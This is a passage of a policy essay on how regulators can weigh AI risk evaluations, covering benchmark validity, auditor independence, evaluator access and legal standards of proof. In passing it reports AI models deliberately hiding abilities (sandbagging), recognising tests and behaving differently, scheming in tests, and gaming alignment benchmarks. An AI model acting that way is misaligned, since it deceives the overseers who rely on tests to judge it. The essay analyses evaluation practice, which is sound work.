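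Models may also have seen the answers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34 per cent of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR draws on, have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those tasks METR used in its benchmark. Both problems would make models look more capable than they are, so a finding of risk can be a false alarm if it rests on a benchmark score rather than a demonstration of the danger itself.

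### Small samples and short deadlines

Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters a lot when a test is small. Six successes out of ten in the invented test are compatible with a true success rate between about 31 and 83 per cent. A small test can also miss a real capability. If the model could take over one network in ten, it would still fail all ten attempts 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the institute would report that it had found nothing. Criminals who then tried it on twenty similar networks would have an 88 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

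More attempts would solve this problem, but they would not remove errors that come from the design of the test, so a badly designed test can give a precise result and still measure the wrong thing. Ryan reports that Anthropic warns that scores can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

Better tests also take time. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and their paper appeared about six months after the last session. A trial of this kind would not fit into the 30 days of access that the American executive order allows, so officials would have to rely on benchmarks or trials of older models instead.

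### Bringing out a model's full ability

Evaluators sometimes know that their tests have not shown a model's full ability. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic tested whether it could time harmful actions to avoid detection. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model was so "under-elicited" in this test that Anthropic had little confidence in the result, and that it had no replacement test. This disclosure is useful because a low score would have looked reassuring without it.

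A model might also hide its ability deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had an AI system read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and look for signs of sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic argued that a model was unlikely to sandbag without revealing it in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts this will stay true of more capable models. If it doesn't, reading more transcripts won't help much to detect sandbagging.

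How hard testers should try to get results from a model depends on which users the regulator is worried about. The novices in the laboratory trial often failed to get accurate answers from the models, and a skilled biologist might have done better with the same models. A test in which specialists spend weeks refining prompts could overstate what a beginner would get from a model and still understate what a hostile government would get. A finding that a model can do something is incomplete unless it includes who used the model and how hard they tried.

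### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, appears to be increasing. OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a published assessment that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. METR (2026) warned in March that evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 was well aligned.

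In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, which is that models behave better when they think they are being watched. OpenAI thinks the gap is partly due to how a model interprets the test's purpose. For example, a model that takes an exercise for a test of skill might treat the warning as part of the puzzle.

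Positive findings are more conclusive than null findings, but the difference is smaller for behaviour than for capability. A model that breaks into a network in a test is capable of doing so, whereas a model that misbehaves in a test may not do so in real use. A single dramatic transcript is good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but poor evidence of how often it would happen.

OpenAI also found that models that did better on the test tended to do better in real use. The test ranked models reasonably well, though it was poor at predicting how often each would ignore a warning. A finding that a new model is worse than its predecessor may therefore be more reliable than a finding that it misbehaves in 3 per cent of cases. This is a problem for legislators, who tend to write fixed thresholds into law.

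### Differences between testers

Two competent evaluators may also disagree about the same model, and few studies have measured how much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies published tests of each other's public models in August 2025. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did especially well or especially badly on scheming, depending on the group of tests. An evaluator who had run only one group could have reached either conclusion in good faith. The exercise revealed less about disagreement between evaluators, because each company used its own tests.

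Government institutes have run joint exercises on the same models, partly to develop common methods, but they may first need to agree on what counts as a good test. When two experts in Bean and colleagues' study independently reviewed the same benchmark paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts were answering set questions about published papers, which is easier than judging whether a model is scheming.

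### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

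The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

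A judge who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low would get the wrong impression. METR's agreement gives little support to Anthropic's claims about its safeguards, and it holds only while the models' abilities stay limited, which may not be long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to the blogger's commentary, models already score too close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to show further improvement. The main reason for thinking the risk low is therefore getting weaker, and it is becoming harder to test whether that reason still holds.

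METR has had similar doubts about other parts of Anthropic's reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In the autumn, METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR still thought the catastrophic risk was low.

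Safeguard tests can miss things too. The August report disclosed a gap that Anthropic had failed to notice for eleven months in the classifiers meant to stop chemical and biological misuse. Any evaluation that found no problem with those classifiers during that time would have been wrong, or at least incomplete.

### The case that some tests are good enough

Regulators need not wait for perfect tests. The case for acting now is strongest in cybersecurity, where the tested task can be almost identical to the dangerous one. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used browser, the browser's maker can confirm that the flaw is real, so nobody has to assume that a proxy task resembles the real one.

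Anthropic acted on evidence of this kind in 2026. In February it had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave them only to selected partners at first, so that the partners could repair important software before attackers had similar tools, and made such models generally available in June. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's account because the company had publicly identified numerous bugs and won the cooperation of leading technology firms, and because a false claim would quickly have backfired. Neither he nor a judge would need to trust Anthropic's testing methods to reach that view.

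Amodei says Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by delaying, but that many companies secured their systems because of the delay. He is defending his own decision, and nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened otherwise. Even if the benefit was much smaller than he thinks, a temporary restriction seems a reasonable response to an ability that outsiders could confirm. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and released them with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. The two companies responded differently to alarming cyber findings partly because they also had to judge safeguards, which are harder to test than abilities.

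The argument doesn't extend to null findings in cybersecurity, because a model that finds no flaws this week may find some next week with better tools. It is also weaker for biology, where no responsible evaluator would make a dangerous pathogen to finish the experiment. It barely applies to loss of human control over AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

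### Reference methods, error rates and replication

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can check its equipment against a sample with a known concentration. It can also take part in blind trials, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. Over time, these checks give a court some idea of how often each laboratory is wrong. Evaluators of AI risk have nothing comparable in routine use. An organiser could hide a known ability in a model, send copies to several evaluators and count how many find it. This would give regulators the figure they most need and don't have, which is an error rate for null findings.

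Evaluators can already do some easier checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two from the social sciences. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If models' scores on a hacking test correlate as strongly with their history scores as with their scores on other hacking tests, the test is probably measuring general ability, and a regulator should be slow to treat it as evidence about hacking.

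Replication is harder because developers and evaluators keep so much secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work on the acceleration of Anthropic's research. KSL reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. She offers METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as an example, but it described its methods without including its prompts or code. An outside scientist could assess the report's reasoning but could not repeat the analysis exactly.

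Work on standards has begun. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for people who design benchmarks. Anthropic recommends that evaluators report statistical uncertainty, document how they set up each test, and check AI graders against human experts. Following this guidance would make findings easier to compare, but it mostly covers how to run and report a test, and a test that follows it can still measure the wrong thing.

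Cotra thinks much of the current talk of auditing and verification is premature. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for an auditor to confirm or refute, and that outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence. If she is right, an official who defers to an audit in this area is deferring mostly to the auditor's personal judgement, because auditors have no agreed standard to apply.

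OpenAI notes that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, a problem water chemists don't face. Evaluators would therefore have to revalidate any reference method as models improve, and an error rate measured on last year's models might be badly wrong for the model a regulator is assessing.

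## When can a regulator rely on an outside evaluator?

A regulator with few specialists has good reasons to use outside evaluators. CAISI's budget is small, and AI companies pay far more than the civil service for the same skills. A research centre outside the civil service can compete with industry for staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. An evaluator that has already built its tests can also start work as soon as a model arrives and spread their cost over many models.

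An evaluator needs both the means to find a danger and a reason to report it, and the company under assessment can weaken either. The company may choose and pay the evaluator. Manufacturers do this with Europe's private certifiers of medical devices, and some of those certifiers have passed dangerous products. The company may also limit what the evaluator sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) says that developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Outsiders often can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

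### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant hired and paid. The system had safeguards: audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

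These safeguards did little. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review, so manufacturers went to court to have the scheme scrapped as useless, but lost in 2010. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ordered the board to act on the reports.

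Duflo and colleagues then worked with the board on a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and required each to use an auditor that the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

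Near the end, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants in both groups so that the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with these measurements.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
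| Auditors' readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The colleges found 59 per cent of readings above it. Even if the auditors correctly reported every compliant plant, only about 44 per cent of their reports of compliance were right (41 ÷ 93). Such a report added little to knowing that 41 per cent of plants complied.

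The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues found that the audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported differently depending on which rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, as the cluster of readings just under the limit shows.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own research centre, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The effect on air pollution was small and may have been chance, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the board's penalties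 explain this pattern, because honest reports led plants to cut pollution only where the board was willing to punish them. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of its responses to readings just above the limit.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the plants got them all together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They doubt that any one change would have worked well alone. For example, an auditor whose readings were rechecked would still gain from a reputation for leniency if it needed plants to hire it. The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to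 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

This would be harder to copy for AI. In the second year of the experiment there were 34 audit firms to assign, but only a few organisations can test a leading model for scheming. The colleges could also check a reading with standard instruments, which evaluators of AI risk don't have. A regulator could still choose the evaluator, pay it from a levy on developers and have a second team rerun a random share of the tests. The White House accord does none of this, since each company hires its own auditor. Illinois requires that an auditor have no financial stake in the developer, but that may not be enough if the developer still selects and pays the auditor.

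### What Boeing didn't tell the regulator

Gujarat's auditors worked for separate firms, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has had an in-house unit whose members can approve designs and test results for the FAA while employed and paid by Boeing. The FAA does this because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, and because it could never hire enough people to inspect every part.

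Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the tail about four times as far as before. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know how much the software had changed. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

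Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault of this kind in about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result. The committee also found that members of the in-house unit had sometimes raised concerns inside the company without passing them on to the FAA. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that separate groups of FAA officials had each received fragments of information about MCAS, which made it hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do.

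Congress kept the arrangement but tightened it in 2020. The FAA now approves the people who serve in these units, and it can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. A regulator that relies on AI developers' own evaluations would need similar safeguards, including a right to every relevant result. That right should cover tests on earlier versions of a model, since Boeing's simulator result was more than four years old when the FAA certified the aircraft.

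### How much evaluators can see

Outside evaluators of AI often have better incentives to share what they know than Boeing's engineers did, but less information. For example, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. The paper divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

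With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. "White-box" access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. If a model refuses to attack a simulated network, a black-box tester may not know whether the model is unable or just unwilling to do it, unless the developer supplies a version without refusals. A white-box tester can train the refusals away and repeat the test.

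| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when release depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels partly to specify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice calls for but does not define. The last entry in the table matters for the four degrees of legal weight, because a null finding should automatically clear a model for release only if the evaluator had white-box access. A legislature that made findings binding while evaluators worked at AL1 would be relying on the tests most likely to miss a risk.

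Evaluation time is the easiest condition to set by law. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluation periods ranging from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The 30 days in the American executive order are about 21 working days, but that is a maximum, so a developer can offer less.

Developers have reason to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator that learns how to get past a model's safeguards could leak the method, and one that works for several companies could carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries use, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts, or with software that lets an evaluator analyse a model without holding a copy. Some advanced privacy tools are still too inefficient for routine use on large models.

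### How much rests on the company's word

A regulator needs to know how much an auditor took on trust, as well as what access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public material, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company, including risks from models that only its staff use. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither of which is feasible yet, auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

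Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. So for now, no audit can rule out that the company misled the auditor. An AAL-1 auditor who accepted Boeing's account of MCAS would have repeated the company's mistakes in an independent report. This is less of a worry when outsiders can check the result themselves, as they can when a model finds a software flaw in a browser.

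They also want audit findings to come with conditions, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a change to the model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days. Any statute that makes a finding presumptive should impose the same limits. Otherwise a developer could rely on a favourable finding about a model it had since modified.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a new body to hold auditors accountable, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They are less definite about who should pay auditors, saying only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration. Given the evidence from Gujarat,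 this looks like the question to settle first. Several of the paper's contributors work for Apollo, METR and other organisations that might carry out the audits, so they have an interest in more audits taking place, though many of the proposed rules would constrain their own employers.

### Federal research centres as assessors

The government could instead pay the assessors itself. Under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities and non-profits run these centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for the government under long-term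 agreements. The centres have secure facilities and experience in cybersecurity, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The complaint about the NSA is slightly overstated, since IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that the director has to consult other officials on both steps. But those officials are all in the executive branch, and consulting them doesn't mean someone else repeats the test.

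A more serious difficulty is that the centres would be independent of developers but not of the NSA. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors all four of the centres that the Federation of American Scientists names. The NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That center would have the same kind of reason to please the NSA that Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants. It would probably help if a laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department rechecked some of the results.

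### Private bodies and public power

American agencies also face a constitutional limit on how much power they can give private evaluators. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives fix wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they regulated. Four years later, it upheld a replacement law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission made the final decision.

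The Court made a similar distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company helps the Federal Communications Commission work out how much they owe. The Court upheld this arrangement because the company's role was advisory. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an agency may take recommendations from private parties as long as it "retains decision-making power" (quoted in Horse Racing Nation, *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review*).

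The hardest recent cases are about horse racing. In 2020 Congress empowered a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the rules, but at first it could review them only for consistency with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then gave the FTC power to cancel or change any of the rules. Three appeals courts have since accepted the rulemaking arrangement.

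The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit on 11 June 2026 that the Authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional because it can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's permission. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the court thought that was too late. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC can control enforcement by writing rules about it. *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that the Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold and that the Authority planned to appeal. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had already petitioned the Supreme Court. The docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that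 in July the Supreme Court extended the deadline for responses to 28 August.

The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, which describes a brief Cato filed in the litigation, raises a second constitutional objection. It argues that the Authority's directors hold significant federal power, so the president, a court or a department head should have appointed them. Duncan rejected this argument because the Authority is a private body. If Cato is right, a private evaluator whose findings are binding on developers might have to be led by government appointees.

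Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that METR found able to take over a defended network. METR would decide how many successes out of ten count as "able", and by changing that number it could change which models are legal. This would weaken the argument the government could make that Congress had set the policy and METR was only reporting a fact. If no agency could overrule METR, the law would have much the same defect as the original horse-racing statute. The defect would be worse if the evaluator were a rival developer, which is close to what the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*.

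The doctrine doesn't restrict voluntary reviews, such as METR's work for Anthropic, because nobody is exercising public power over the developer. It also doesn't prevent Congress from giving binding force to the findings of a government body such as CAISI. The federal research centres are a mixed case, since private institutions run them with public money. Leaving the final decision to federal agencies, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, should avoid the problem.

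### What the agency has to keep

An agency that adopts an outside evaluator's finding should set the standard itself. If the law refers to models that can take over a defended network, the agency should say what defences the network must have, how much human help the model may get, and how often it has to succeed. The evaluator should report raw results as well as a conclusion, so the agency can apply its own standard and see when the evaluator has used a different one.

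The agency also needs the power to reject or change a finding before it takes effect, and staff who know enough to use that power. Formal power was not enough in Gujarat, where the board could strike off dishonest auditors, or in the United States, where the FAA could have done more of the 737 MAX checks itself. A small technical team that can read test records and question an evaluator would do more to keep the decision under public control than having an official sign the evaluator's report.

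The agency should also be the one to issue demands for access, orders to withhold a model, and fines. Following the Fifth Circuit's view of enforcement would add little burden, even if the Supreme Court rejects it. The agency could sign the demand and the evaluator could run the test under it, much as the European Commission can do with the experts it appoints.

The agency should choose the evaluator, control its pay, and have someone else redo part of the work. The recheck needn't be extensive. If an evaluator misreported ten results and the agency had a second team recheck a random fifth of all results, the recheck would have about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Whether the second team noticed the error would depend on how well it could repeat the test, and tests for network attacks are easier to repeat than tests for scheming.

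Until agencies have these powers, they will often have to use findings from evaluators that developers chose and paid. An evaluator that reports a danger in its client's model is acting against its own commercial interest, so the agency can give the report substantial weight, subject to the usual doubts about the test. If the same evaluator finds no danger, that is the result the client hoped for, so the agency should treat it as little better than the developer's own assurance unless the evaluator had good access and the result was independently rechecked.

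## How sure must anyone be before a finding stops a release?

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator with full access to a model can be wrong. An agency that receives a finding that a model is dangerous therefore has to decide how likely the danger must be before it stops the release. Lawyers call this threshold a standard of proof. They usually describe it in words rather than numbers, which hides how much the right threshold depends on the harm a mistake would do.

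### Suspicion, evidence and proof

Reasonable suspicion is the weakest standard that matters here. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy sheriff checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck on the assumption that the owner was driving. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop, explaining that reasonable suspicion requires more than a hunch but considerably less than showing that wrongdoing is more likely than not. The EU's scientific panel must meet roughly this standard to alert the AI Office to a model, since it needs only a reason to suspect a concrete risk.

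In most civil cases, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously called this the default in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay for food salespeople, reasoning that the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". A hospital suing a developer over a cyberattack would normally have to meet this standard.

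American agencies use the same standard when they hold formal hearings. The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager named Steadman from working with investment advisers, and he argued that so severe a penalty required stronger proof. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument in *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981), holding that Congress had already chosen the preponderance standard in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule or order, so an agency that wanted to ban a model after such a hearing would have to prove its case by that standard. That part of the Act doesn't cover the many decisions agencies make without a formal hearing.

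Substantial evidence is mainly the test a court applies when it reviews an agency's findings, rather than a standard of proof. It means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if another reasonable person would reject it. The Federal Trade Commission once disciplined a lawyer on substantial evidence, which it described as "something less than the weight of the evidence". The D.C. Circuit, in *Charlton v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), required a preponderance of the evidence. So the agency must think the danger more likely than not, while the reviewing court asks only whether a reasonable person could have thought so.

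Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard than a preponderance, though courts don't fix a percentage. In *E.M.D. Sales*, the Supreme Court said it applies when a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as removing someone's citizenship. A developer might argue that a ban on release is just as drastic. A developer might also argue that publishing a model is speech, since the Court has required clear and convincing evidence in some free-speech cases. The argument that a ban is drastic enough looks weak, because Steadman faced a lifetime bar under the preponderance standard, although he never claimed that the Constitution entitled him to a stricter one.

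### What a mistake would cost

The preponderance standard makes sense if stopping a safe model is about as bad as releasing a dangerous one. If it isn't, the threshold should move. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_h the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and C_d the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of *p* × C_h, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_d. Stopping is the better choice when

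$$p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_d, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_d}{C_d + C_h}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm of releasing a dangerous model and the harm of delaying a safe one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is the preponderance standard. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives an equivalent rule for how much evidence a clean test must supply before a developer releases a model.

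The formula assumes that stopping a dangerous model prevents the whole loss. If a rival could release a similar model a month later, C_h should include only the harm that stopping this one would avoid.

Suppose that 2 per cent of new models can take over a defended company network, and that a test flags 80 per cent of these dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real evaluations. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them along with 98 of the 980 safe models. A positive finding therefore raises the probability of danger from 2 per cent to 14 per cent (16 ÷ 114), and a null finding lowers it to about 0.5 per cent (4 ÷ 886).

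| Cost of releasing a dangerous model, relative to delaying a safe one | Threshold | No test (2%) | Positive finding (14%) | Null finding (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Release | Release | Release |
| 4 times | 20% | Release | Release | Release |
| 20 times | 4.8% | Release | Stop | Release |
| 100 times | 1% | Stop | Stop | Release |

In the example, an agency that must show danger to be more likely than not can't act even after a fairly good test comes back positive, because dangerous models are rare and most alarms are therefore false. A regulator who thinks a dangerous release is 20 times as bad as a delay should stop the model anyway, while one who thinks it is four times as bad should allow the release. At a ratio of 100, the regulator should hold back even an untested model until it passes, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the developer.

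Some critics would reject this calculation because it starts from an invented 2 per cent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of risk from human-level AI because nobody has past data to calibrate predictions. That is a fair objection to precise figures, but the regulator still has to release the model or withhold it, and can work out how common dangerous models must be to justify withholding one. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as stopping a safe one, a positive finding from this test justifies stopping a model when more than about one in 160 such models is dangerous. Meeting the preponderance standard would require more than one in nine to be dangerous. A regulator may be able to judge whether the true share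 is above or below one in 160 without being able to estimate it.

### A second positive finding

If a second test with the same error rates also comes back positive, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the probability of danger rises to about 57 per cent, just enough for the agency to meet the preponderance standard. On average, the second test flags 12.8 of the 16 dangerous models that the first test flagged, and 9.8 of the 98 safe ones.

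Two tests of the same ability often share a flaw, such as using undefended networks. Suppose that flaw makes the second test repeat a fraction of the first one's false alarms, but the second test otherwise works as before.

| Share of false alarms repeated because of a common flaw | Dangerous models flagged twice | Safe models flagged twice | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
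| One in ten | 12.8 | 18.6 | 41% |
| Half | 12.8 | 53.9 | 19% |

The result drops below 50 per cent once the tests share more than about 3 per cent of the false alarms. If they share half, the second finding adds very little. An agency that relies on two evaluators to meet the preponderance standard should expect the developer's lawyers to focus mainly on what the evaluators had in common.

The same problem occurs inside a single test. Designers often write test prompts in families, such as 25 rewordings of one request, and a model tends to respond similarly to prompts in the same family. Kaur calculates that even a modest correlation within families of 25 can mean that 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

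Kaur also warns against relying on attack success rates. If a team of attackers gets the behaviour it is looking for from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its success against a new model would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 2 per cent to only 2.1 per cent. A high success rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the same methods succeed against acceptable models.

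### The Benzene case

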